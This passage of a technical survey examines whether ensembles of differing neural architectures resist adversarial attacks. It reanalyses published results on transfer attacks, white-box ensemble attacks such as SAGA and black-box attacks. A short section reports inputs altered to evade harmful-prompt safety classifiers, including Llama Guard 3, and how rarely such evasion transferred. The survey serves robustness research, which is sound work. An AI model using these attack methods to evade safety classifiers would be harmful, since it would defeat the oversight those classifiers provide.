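| Learning rate and weight decay | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or supervision | 26% | 31% |

Across the 69 architectures, the typical transfer rate was 15%. Varying the architecture therefore reduces transfer effectively, but changing how a single design learns achieves most of the same reduction. The 15% rate also overstates the effect of architecture alone, because the 69 networks' training methods partly differed too. Ensemble search usually trains every member the same way, so its members differ only in architecture and random initialization.

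### What this means for cell-based search

Architectures from the DARTS and NAS-Bench-201 search spaces also differ less from one another than the ones in these experiments. Every candidate in both spaces is a convolutional network, so a search there cannot return a transformer paired with a convolutional network, the combination that had the lowest transfer rates.

Hwang and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much the remaining variety affects transfer. They described each network by 13 components and fitted a model that predicts how well an attack transfers between two networks from the components in which the networks differ. The base type (convolutional, transformer or multilayer perceptron) mattered most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as normalisation, the activation function or the presence of attention. The type of convolution hardly mattered.

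Cell search varies only the inside of the cell and keeps most of the influential components fixed, including the first layer. Members of a searched ensemble are therefore likely to share more weaknesses than the 15% average suggests. This inference is indirect, because the 69 networks include no two candidates from DARTS or NAS-Bench-201. The same reasoning casts doubt on Shu and colleagues' method of spreading members out by the number of operations in which they differ, since swapping one convolution for another may leave the vulnerable directions almost unchanged.

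*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) counts only 6,466 distinct architectures among the 15,625 candidates in NAS-Bench-201, because skip connections and missing edges can make two cell descriptions equivalent. A method that samples descriptions can therefore draw two different descriptions of the same network.

Networks from separate searches do not look especially independent. When Hwang and colleagues grouped 69 networks into ten clusters by how well attacks transferred between them, one cluster consisted of networks produced by or associated with architecture search, including EfficientNet-B2 and FBNetV3-G. The networks in this cluster share a small first convolution and a mechanism that reweights channels, which may explain the cluster better than their origin in a search.

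Attacks made on hand-designed networks transfer poorly to some searched ones. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), examples made on one ResNet-50 fooled another ResNet-50 57% of the time on ImageNet, but fooled the searched networks MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0 only 28% and 16% of the time. Making the examples on several sets of ResNet-50 weights, with about the same training computation, raised the three rates to 85%, 60% and 40%. Because the source architecture stayed the same, much of the poor transfer came from using a weak source.

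### Attacks that narrow the gap

Every measured transfer rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve, even when the source model has the same architecture and training as the target. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that stopping the source model's training early produced attacks that beat the best previous method by seven to ten percentage points.

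More recent work aims specifically at transfer between architecture families. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) observe that a convolutional network, especially in its early layers, combines values from a small neighbourhood, while transformers and multilayer perceptrons relate distant parts of an image. Their Feature Permutation Attack rearranges some values inside the source network while computing the gradient. The better version swaps neighbouring values. The rearrangement makes the attack rely less on the source's exact local patterns and requires no extra training.

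They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on 14 other ImageNet networks. The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from their results for each target. Iterated FGSM is the basic attack, and LinBP is a strong earlier method.

| Attack | 7 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 3 multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
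| LinBP | 55.4 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
| Feature Permutation Attack | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

The largest gain over LinBP was 16.6 percentage points on a multilayer perceptron, 15.3 on a transformer and 7.7 on a convolutional network. The success rate on transformers rose from about an eighth of the rate on convolutional networks to more than two fifths of it. The gap in percentage points did not shrink, because the rate on convolutional networks rose too. PNASNet, another product of architecture search, was the hardest convolutional target for every attack, but the success rate on it still rose from 18.9% to 39.7%. PNASNet takes larger images than ResNet-50, which may explain some of its resistance.

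Pairing a convolutional network with a transformer therefore still helps against an attacker who has only the convolutional network, but it helps much less against one who has source models from both families. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case. Its attack, NAMEA, uses two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as sources, none of which is the target.

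Zou and colleagues argue that simply averaging such sources works poorly because their gradients point in very different directions. The networks also rely on different parts of an image. When the researchers covered the regions that mattered most to ResNet-18, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers. NAMEA therefore computes one gradient from the regions each source relies on and another from the rest of the image, and combines them.

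At a budget of 8/255, its success rate was on average 15.0 percentage points higher than that of AdaEA, the attack of Chen, Yin and colleagues, and 9.6 points higher than that of SMER, a 2024 method. In its strongest form, it fooled nine unseen transformers 77.5% of the time on average and eight unseen convolutional networks 83.7% of the time. Averaging the same four sources, with the same underlying attack, fooled the transformers 50.0% of the time and the convolutional networks 63.5%. An attacker can greatly reduce an ensemble's accuracy without access to its members if they can guess which architecture families it contains and download a small public network from each.

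Training can also reduce the differences between architectures. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, generated adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on four small ImageNet networks, three convolutional and one transformer, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They then measured the accuracy of eight larger networks, also in both versions, on these examples.

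| Source | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower target accuracy means more transfer. Adversarially trained targets performed fairly well on examples from ordinary sources and poorly on examples from adversarially trained ones, whether or not source and target belonged to the same family. Awad and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training leading different networks to rely on similar features. Their test images included some that the targets would have mislabelled without an attack, so these figures are not pure transfer rates, but that cannot explain the difference between two sources tested on the same targets. Adversarial training therefore makes each member of an architecture ensemble stronger but may also make the members' remaining weaknesses more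 alike.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) includes a small test on text, using four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Leong took inputs altered to evade one classifier and measured how much the classifiers' scores differed on them. Whether two classifiers belonged to the same architectural family explained only 1.1% of the variance in that difference (p = 0.070), and the largest average difference was between two classifiers from the same family.

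This measures score differences, not transfer. Leong also warns that the six pairs reuse the same four models and prompts, so the result does not show that architecture is irrelevant. A direct transfer test used 50 inputs that had fooled a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa. None of them fooled Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier from another family, which puts the true transfer rate below about 7%. But attacks also rarely transferred between versions of a single DeBERTa model saved at different points in training, succeeding in 2 of the 28 cases where the second version had initially flagged the prompt. These samples are too small to attribute the failure to fool Llama Guard 3 to its different architecture.

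## When the attacker sees only one member of the ensemble

Transfer rates cover only the networks that the attack was not crafted on. An ensemble's prediction also depends on the attacked network, so that network's errors count too. Shu and colleagues tested this case on three-member ensembles that NESBS had sampled from its distribution over architectures. To their knowledge, they were the first to test ensemble search as a defence against adversarial attacks.

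### How the test works

The members are full-sized DARTS networks that learned from ordinary images, without adversarial training. The test runs as follows:

1. Give the attacker the architecture and weights of one member.
2. Let the attacker alter the test images to fool that member.
3. Measure the member's accuracy on the altered images.
4. Show the same images to the whole ensemble and measure its accuracy.
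5. Repeat with each of the other two members as the target, and average the three rounds.

Shu and colleagues used four attacks. FGSM and PGD had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.008. The Carlini–Wagner attack measured changes by Euclidean distance and took up to 50 steps. They give no budget for AutoAttack and say only that they used Croce and Hein's configuration.

"Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling" compares both versions of NESBS with NES-RS and with deep ensembles of three designs: the published DARTS cell, a cell from the early weight-sharing search ENAS, and RobNet-free, which came from a search for robust architectures.

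### Why this is a transfer attack

Shu and colleagues call all four attacks white-box, which is accurate for the attacked member but misleading for the ensemble, because the attacker sees only one of its three members. Against the ensemble, each is a transfer attack, which succeeds only if the change to the input also worsens the two hidden members' predictions or makes the attacked member wrong with enough confidence to outweigh them.

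Shu and colleagues argue that the setting is "reasonably practical" when a producer has to make only one model of an ensemble public. A company might release one network for others to inspect and keep two more on its servers. But it could also publish a network that is not in the ensemble, and then the attacker would no longer be guaranteed a share of the vote.

The argument also assumes that the attacker uses only the published member. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examines attackers who cannot see the target but can download other models trained for the same task. It tests 264 attacks, combining 11 algorithms with 24 public models, and the strongest reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0% accuracy. Hiding the network's weights did not protect it in that test, and the hidden members of a NESBS ensemble are undefended in the same sense. Sitawarin and colleagues add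 that attackers can recover hidden weights from software that runs on users' devices, and that a well-funded attacker can train a substitute. The test by Shu and colleagues therefore measures protection against an attacker with only one good source model.

### How an average survives a fooled member

Suppose an attacker alters an image of a cat so that member A classifies it as a dog with nearly 100% confidence. The other two members still classify it as a cat, but with somewhat less confidence than before.

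| Member | Cat | Dog | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The ensemble still answers "cat". If the same change had affected B a little more, so that B gave "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.40, the averages would be 0.43 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog". The ensemble would then be wrong even though two of its three members are right. A transfer rate would count both B and C as not fooled. Low transfer therefore protects an averaged ensemble only if the hidden members also stay confident.

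How confident they must be depends on the size of the ensemble. Let $m_i$ be member $i$'s margin, the probability it gives the correct label minus the probability it gives some wrong label. The average favours the correct label over that wrong one when the margins add up to more than zero. An attacker can push the margin of the attacked member no lower than −1, so the ensemble is safe if the others satisfy

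$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{attacked}} m_i \;>\; \frac{1}{M-1}$$

for every wrong label. With three members, the two hidden ones need an average margin above 0.5. With ten members, the nine hidden ones need only 0.11.

The kind of attack matters for the same reason. PGD keeps raising the loss after the member's prediction has changed, so the member can end up very confident in the wrong label. Shu and colleagues set the Carlini–Wagner attack to require no extra confidence, so a change that barely flips the member's prediction is enough. If A gave "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.49, its vote would almost cancel out, and B and C would decide the answer. Such an attack can greatly reduce one member's accuracy while having little effect on the ensemble's.

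### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of altered images that each whole ensemble classified correctly.

| Ensemble | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, RobNet | 85.25 | 77.48 | 86.53 | 45.51 |
| Deep ensemble, ENAS | 87.94 | 86.57 | 85.20 | 50.96 |
| Deep ensemble, DARTS | 88.21 | 82.02 | 82.46 | 49.67 |
| NES-RS | 89.32 | 85.22 | 86.75 | 53.80 |
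| NESBS, Monte Carlo | 89.15 | 85.35 | 86.86 | 56.90 |
| NESBS, SVGD-RD | 89.86 | 85.37 | 86.00 | 57.15 |

The ensembles differ most under AutoAttack, where both versions of NESBS do best. SVGD-RD leads NES-RS by 3.4 points, the ENAS copies by 6.2 and the DARTS copies by 7.5. Under PGD, however, the best ensemble is three copies of ENAS, which beats SVGD-RD by 1.2 points. FGSM is the weakest test, and the ensembles score nearly the same under it.

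The Carlini–Wagner results follow the pattern in the example. The attack reduced a single RobNet to 5.74% accuracy, but an ensemble of three RobNet copies scored 86.53%, slightly more than SVGD-RD. The copies share the same architecture, so a recovery this large does not require different designs. Accuracy recovered because the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled one set of weights.

Shu and colleagues conclude that ensembles significantly improve adversarial defence, because every ensemble did better than its attacked member. Ensembles of copies did too, so the case for architecture ensembles depends on whether different designs do better than copies. To judge that, we need to know where each ensemble's accuracy comes from.

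### Splitting the result in two

Shu and colleagues report accuracy under attack for the attacked member and for the whole ensemble, but not the gain from the other members. Each entry in the next table gives the attacked member's accuracy followed by this gain, in percentage points. The gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus the attacked member's.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
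|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, RobNet | 21.35 + 24.16 | 41.81 + 35.67 | 7.31 + 17.25 | 18.18 + 34.43 |
| Deep ensemble, ENAS | 31.71 + 19.25 | 59.51 + 27.06 | 11.53 + 15.48 | 28.87 + 27.92 |
| Deep ensemble, DARTS | 29.97 + 19.70 | 57.71 + 24.31 | 11.20 + 15.66 | 28.78 + 28.32 |
| NES-RS | 35.00 + 18.80 | 65.59 + 19.63 | 12.01 + 15.48 | 30.68 + 28.12 |
| NESBS, Monte Carlo | 36.02 + 20.88 | 63.60 + 21.75 | 13.11 + 16.76 | 33.37 + 26.99 |
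| NESBS, SVGD-RD | 37.55 + 19.60 | 65.53 + 19.84 | 14.62 + 16.45 | 35.02 + 24.94 |

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the gains are almost the same for copies and for different architectures: 19.6 points for SVGD-RD, 18.8 for NES-RS, 19.3 for the ENAS copies, and 19.7 for the DARTS copies. SVGD-RD's members are 7.6 points more accurate under attack than the DARTS copies, which accounts for its entire lead over them. More accurate members also account for 94% of its lead over the ENAS copies and about three quarters of its lead over NES-RS. Monte Carlo sampling is the exception, because two thirds of its 3.1-point lead over NES-RS comes from a larger gain.

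Under PGD on CIFAR-10, SVGD-RD, which combines different architectures, does worse on this measure than the ensemble of ENAS copies. Its members are individually six points more accurate than the ENAS copies, but combining the ENAS copies adds seven points more accuracy than combining the SVGD-RD members.

The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. Under AutoAttack, SVGD-RD has 31.07% accuracy and the DARTS copies have 26.86%, and about four fifths of that difference comes from the higher accuracy of the SVGD-RD members. Under PGD, SVGD-RD has 59.96% and the DARTS copies have 57.10%. The SVGD-RD members are 6.2 points more accurate than the DARTS members, but they gain 3.4 points less from ensembling, so the ensemble keeps less than half of their advantage.

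### The gain as a share of the accuracy lost

Comparing gains in points puts an ensemble with strong members at a slight disadvantage, because it has less accuracy to recover. For example, the most an ensemble can gain is 80 points if the attacked member scores 20%, but 60 if it scores 40%. The next table therefore divides each gain by the accuracy lost, counted as 100% minus the attacked member's accuracy. These percentages are also derived from Shu and colleagues' figures and do not appear in their paper.

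| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, RobNet | 30.7 | 61.3 | 18.6 | 42.1 |
| Deep ensemble, ENAS | 28.2 | 66.8 | 17.5 | 39.3 |
| Deep ensemble, DARTS | 28.1 | 57.5 | 17.6 | 39.8 |
| NES-RS | 28.9 | 57.0 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| NESBS, Monte Carlo | 32.6 | 59.8 | 19.3 | 40.5 |
| NESBS, SVGD-RD | 31.4 | 57.6 | 19.3 | 38.4 |

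NESBS has a slight advantage on this measure under AutoAttack. Its ensembles recover 31% to 33% of the loss on CIFAR-10, compared with 28% for the copies of ENAS and DARTS, and their lead is smaller on CIFAR-100. But the copies of RobNet nearly match them on both datasets, and NES-RS, whose members also have different architectures, does no better than copies. Under PGD, a deep ensemble recovers the largest share on both datasets.

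Measuring the loss from 100% accuracy includes images that a member would have misclassified without an attack. Where Shu and colleagues report the members' ordinary accuracy, the loss can be measured from that instead. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the DARTS copies then recover 29.3% of the loss, NES-RS 30.3%, Monte Carlo sampling 34.1% and SVGD-RD 32.8%, which is the same order as when the loss is measured from 100%.

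Neither calculation measures transfer directly. Each gain is the number of images that the attacked member gets wrong and the ensemble gets right, minus the number for which the reverse is true. Shu and colleagues do not report how accurate the two hidden members were on the altered images. A small gain could mean that the changes fooled the hidden members too, or that they classified the images correctly but with too little confidence to outweigh the attacked member.

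Small differences in the gains also deserve little weight. The published standard deviations measure only how much the result depends on which of the three members the attacker holds, not the variation that would come from searching or training again. For SVGD-RD under AutoAttack, the standard deviation for the whole ensemble is 0.20 points, so a producer could publish any of the three members with much the same result. The differences between members of different ensembles are more reliable. Under AutoAttack, the SVGD-RD members are six to eight points more accurate than the copies of ENAS and DARTS, while members of the same ensemble typically differ by about a point.

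### Why the members are sturdier

Shu and colleagues note that the architectures NESBS selects are individually more robust than RobNet and DARTS, but they do not explain why. The search used only ordinary validation images, so it did not reward resistance to attack.

In Shu and colleagues' figures, the members' robustness follows neither their size nor their accuracy on ordinary images. The NES-RS members average 3.0 million weights and resist AutoAttack better than the DARTS copies with 3.3 million or the ENAS copies with 3.8 million. The DARTS copies are less robust than the NES-RS members even though they have the lowest average error on ordinary images of the four ensembles for which it is reported.

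Shu and colleagues did not test a deep ensemble of a single NESBS architecture, which would show whether mixing designs matters here. If three copies of an average SVGD-RD member gained the 19 or 20 points that the ENAS and DARTS copies gain under AutoAttack, they would score about 57% on CIFAR-10, the same as the mixed ensemble. The results could therefore mean only that ensemble search is a good way to find one robust architecture.

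### An earlier comparison with ten members

Shu and colleagues take the idea of defending with an ensemble from *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2017). Strauss and colleagues had already compared an ensemble of ten small convolutional networks with the same architecture to one whose ten architectures varied slightly, for instance by an extra layer or some extra filters. The attack took eight small FGSM steps using the gradient of one member, within a perturbation budget of 0.02.

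On CIFAR-10, a single network of the shared design had 11.9% accuracy under this attack, and an ensemble of ten copies had 52.3%, a gain of 40.4 points. With mixed designs, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 52.6%, a gain of 41.2 points. Under one-step FGSM with a budget of 0.03, the copies gained slightly more than the mixed designs, 27.6 points compared with 27.0.

Bagging, which trains each network on a different random sample of the training images, worked better than varying the design. It raised accuracy under the repeated attack from 12.8% to 56.2%. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that changes in training can reduce transfer as effectively as changes in architecture. But the designs in the mixed ensemble were very similar, so the experiment cannot show how well more varied designs would work.

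The attacked member supplies only a tenth of the average, yet the accuracy of the ten copies fell from 84.5% on ordinary images to 52.3% under attack. One member could hardly cause so large a drop alone, so the attack must have transferred to many of the other nine.

### How strong the attacks were

The accuracies in the NESBS test are surprisingly high for networks without adversarial training. Under PGD, single members other than RobNet classified 58% to 66% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. By contrast, in the *TRS* experiments, PGD with a budget of 0.01 reduced the accuracy of an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients to zero.

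The step size may be part of the reason. Each PGD step covered 80% of the budget, whereas Croce and Hein found that the version of standard PGD that most often performed best used momentum and steps of a quarter of the budget. The scale of the pixel values may matter more, but Shu and colleagues don't specify which scale they used. CIFAR-10 software commonly divides pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, before passing them to the network. A budget of 0.01 in those units would be only about 0.6/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 2.6/255 if the values weren't divided.

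The AutoAttack budget is even less certain, because Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 tests include $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 and 0.031 and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) gives 8/255 as the default. At that budget, Croce and Hein measured 44.0% accuracy for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 59.5% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network they tested. If Shu and colleagues also used 8/255, a single SVGD-RD member, at 37.55%, would come close to the Mądry network without any adversarial training. That is hard to believe, because all eight ordinary networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested fell to zero accuracy under APGD at almost the same budget. Shu and colleagues probably used a much weaker attack, so their 57.15% is not comparable with published AutoAttack scores.

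All six ensembles presumably faced the same settings, so the comparison between them holds at whatever budget was used, but it may not hold at a larger one. At a budget of 0.031, Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks transferred between copies of one design at least 86% of the time, which would leave a deep ensemble with little accuracy. An ensemble of different architectures could have a clearer advantage at that budget if attacks transferred less between its members, but no one has published that test for members from the DARTS space.

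## When the attacker can aim at the whole ensemble

In the NESBS test, the attacker had access to only one of the three networks. The third premise is that something always prevents an attacker from attacking all the members at once. Otherwise, the attacker can run PGD on the averaged output, because the ensemble is one large differentiable network.

When the attacker can target the whole ensemble, different architectures can help only by making the combined network harder to fool than its members. A linear model gives a rough estimate of how much harder.

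### The gain in a linear model

Suppose each member chooses between two labels using a linear score $s_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, which is positive when the member is right. Suppose also that at some image every member has the same score $m$ (its margin) and every gradient $w_i$ has the same length $g$. An attacker must move the image a Euclidean distance of at least $m/g$ to fool any one member.

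The ensemble averages the scores, so its margin is also $m$, but its gradient is the average $\bar{w}$ of the members' gradients. If $\rho$ is the mean cosine of the angle between two members' gradients, then

$$\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i \cdot w_j = g^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}.$$

The $M$ terms with $i = j$ contribute $g^2$ each, and the other $M(M-1)$ contribute $\rho g^2$ on average. The distance to the ensemble's boundary is therefore

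$$\frac{m}{\lVert \bar{w} \rVert} = \frac{m}{g} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}}.$$

The table gives the second factor, by which averaging multiplies the distance.

| Members | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.41 | 1.05 |

Adding members hardly helps if their gradients are well aligned. An ensemble of unlimited size with $\rho = 0.9$ gains less than a two-member ensemble with $\rho = 0.5$.

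Even in the best case, where their gradients are perpendicular, three members offer a modest gain. At a budget of 8/255, measured on the Euclidean scale, they would do as well as one member at 4.6/255. This helps only if a single network still has some accuracy at 4.6/255, and ordinarily trained networks have very little. In the *TRS* experiments, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had no accuracy at about 2.6/255.

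Most tests limit the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean distance, which makes the gain from averaging less predictable. The distance to the boundary becomes $m$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If two members have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its absolute entries sum to 1, the same as for each member, so averaging gains nothing. If the gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, their average is $(1, 0)$. Its absolute entries sum to 1 instead of 2, so the distance doubles. Both pairs are perpendicular, but under a per-pixel limit averaging helps only where attacking the members requires opposite changes to the same pixel.

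Unlike the gradients of linear networks, those of real networks change with the input, so an attacker who recomputes them after every step can also look for a direction in which the members agree.

### Small random DARTS networks attacked as one

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, ran a whole-ensemble attack on architectures from the DARTS search space. They wanted to know whether a network's design alone can protect it, so they did no adversarial training. They built and tested each ensemble as follows:

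1. Draw random cells from the DARTS space, with no search.
2. Stack copies of each cell into a small network. The networks together have 20 cells, as many as one standard DARTS network, for instance 12, 6 and 2.
3. Train the networks separately on CIFAR-10, dividing the usual 600 passes through the data among them according to their number of cells.
4. Train a small linear network for two passes to combine their outputs.
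5. Attack the result as a single network.

The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and took ten steps. PGD used a step size of 2/255, and AutoPGD (also called APGD) had ten random restarts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ± showing the variation over four repetitions of the whole procedure. PC-DARTS is a later method for searching the same space.

| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoPGD |
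|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.03 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05 | 9.84 | 8.36 |
| One random cell, 20 copies | 95.57 ± 0.40 | 14.47 ± 4.70 | 12.56 ± 4.16 |
| Ensemble of small random networks | 93.77 ± 0.39 | 21.68 ± 0.35 | 20.78 ± 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.48 | 24.27 | 23.13 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74 | 26.21 | 24.35 |

Devaguptapu and colleagues report that the ensemble improves on PC-DARTS by nearly 12 percentage points. Single networks of random cells are a closer comparison, because they also involved no search and have about the same number of weights, 2.7 million. The ensemble outperforms them by 7.2 points under PGD and 8.2 under AutoPGD.

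The ensemble was also far more consistent. Robustness varied so much among the single random networks that one only 1.5 standard deviations better than average would match the ensemble. A designer could therefore reach about 22% either by combining several random cells or by testing a number of them under attack and keeping the best.

The ensemble's extra robustness came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, 1.8 points below the single random networks and 3.3 below DARTS. Among the study's single networks, the five hand-designed ones were also less accurate on ordinary images than the five searched ones (93% to 95%, against 97% to 98%) but more accurate under PGD (20% to 26%, against 3% to 11%). The ensemble resembles a hand-designed network on both measures. ResNet-18, a standard design with about four times as many weights, is slightly less accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images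 and 2.6 points more accurate under PGD, and DenseNet-169 is more accurate on both.

### The missing control

The ensemble's members have different cells, but they are also shallower and less trained than the single random networks, and a learned layer combines their outputs. Any of these differences could affect robustness. A control is needed in which every member uses the same random cell, with the same sizes, training and combining layer. If that ensemble also reached about 22%, the variety of cells would have contributed nothing. Devaguptapu and colleagues did not test this control, so their result is evidence for this way of building a network but not for mixing architectures.

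*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) includes a suitable pair of ensembles to compare, one made of three MobileNets and the other of a ResNet18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet. But the paper is designed to compare adversarial training methods, and the three architectures in the mixed ensemble differ in quality as well as type.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also conclude that search algorithms, not the DARTS space, are at fault, because random cells were more robust than searched ones. A search that rewards only accuracy on ordinary images may well favour fragile cells, but it doesn't always, since NESBS searches that way too and its members were more robust than the DARTS cell.

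### Why 22% is probably too high

As in the NESBS test, the accuracies under PGD are suspiciously high. At almost the same nominal budget, 0.031, Mahmood and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both their ResNets to 0.0% with 20 steps of PGD, while Devaguptapu and colleagues report 24% for ResNet-18. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the allowed range, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

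The scale of the pixel values may explain this, as it may for Shu and colleagues' test. A budget of 8/255 on rescaled pixel values would be only about 2/255 on the original scale. Devaguptapu and colleagues describe the budget as noise added to each pixel but do not give the scale.

A weak attack can also put networks in the wrong order. Under one-step FGSM, DARTS was more accurate than ResNet-18 (58.5% compared with 52.4%), but under ten-step PGD it was much less accurate (7.1% compared with 24.3%). A stronger attack could change the ranking again, so the ensemble's lead over single random networks might not hold, and its 21.68% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

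### A transformer and a convolutional network

Mahmood and colleagues tested a pair of architectures that differ far more than any two DARTS cells. Their ensemble combines the vision transformer ViT-L-16 with a large convolutional network, BiT-M-R101x3 in both CIFAR tests and the bigger BiT-M-R152x4 in the ImageNet test. For each image, the ensemble picks one of the two networks at random and returns its answer instead of averaging their outputs, so its expected accuracy is the average of the two networks' accuracies. An attack has to fool both networks to succeed every time.

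Low transfer makes this ensemble look safe when we mistakenly assume that the attacker uses only one of its two networks. Mahmood and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, where an attack on the transformer alone fooled it every time, but the same images fooled the convolutional network only 26.3% of the time. Averaging these rates would give the attack a success rate of about 63% and the ensemble a robust accuracy of about 37%.

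Their own attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), uses both. At each step it changes the image in the direction of the sign of

$$G = \alpha_1\, \varphi \odot \nabla_x L_{\text{ViT}} + \alpha_2\, \nabla_x L_{\text{conv}}.$$

The two gradients measure how each network's loss changes with each pixel value. The map $\varphi$ gives more weight to the parts of the image that the transformer's attention layers rely on, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker chooses the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The budget was 0.031 for CIFAR and 0.062 for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images that both networks had labelled correctly.

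| Images | Weights ($\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$) | Transformer | Convolutional network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9998, 0.0002 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.7 | 48.9 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9985, 0.0015 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.5, 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.99, 0.01 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

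With tuned weights, the attack succeeded on 74% of images for CIFAR-10 and 84% for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues report a success rate of 91.8%, but the accuracies they list imply 87.3%. They also paired ViT-L-16 with an ordinary ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, and SAGA reduced that ensemble's accuracy to 15.0%.

The weights matter because the two networks' gradients can differ greatly in size. Suppose that at one pixel the convolutional network's gradient is −5 and the transformer's is +0.002. With equal weights the sum is negative, so the attack follows the convolutional network's gradient and not the transformer's. With weights of 0.0002 and 0.9998, the two terms are −0.001 and +0.002, and the sum is positive. On CIFAR-10, the attack with equal weights fooled the convolutional network almost every time but the transformer only 5% of the time. Testing with equal weights alone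 would have made the ensemble's accuracy look nearly twice as high as it was under the tuned attack.

The remaining 26% accuracy is higher than either network's alone, since PGD left ViT-L-16 with 1.2% and BiT-M-R101x3 with 0%. Fooling two very different networks with one change is evidently harder than fooling one, as the linear model predicts. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine, a step along their average lowers all the margins equally, so the members cross their boundaries together. For two members, this happens at up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the usual distance. But SAGA used the same pair of weights for every image and step, and Mahmood and colleagues note that an attacker could optimise the weights too. The true robust accuracy is therefore probably below 26%.

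### The same ensemble against black-box attackers

SAGA needs the weights of both networks. Mahmood and colleagues also tested attackers who have neither, using the same budgets.

The RayS attack sends the defence up to 10,000 altered versions of each image and uses only the labels returned. Under this attack, ViT-L-16 alone kept only 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BiT-M-R101x3 alone kept 3.7%. The ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. The ensemble lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images, averaging 98.2%, 92.8% and 85.4% on the three datasets.

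This gain could come from the differences between the ensemble's members, the randomness in its output, or both. RayS compares the labels of slightly different images to find where the label changes. If the defence can return different labels for the same image, those comparisons become unreliable, whatever the architectures are. The gain under RayS therefore cannot all be attributed to mixing designs.

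The second attacker has all the CIFAR-10 training images, asks the ensemble to label them, and trains a substitute network on those labels for a transfer attack. The substitute was ViT-B-32, a smaller transformer pretrained on the same large image collection as the ensemble's members. The ensemble was 57% accurate under this attack, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model.

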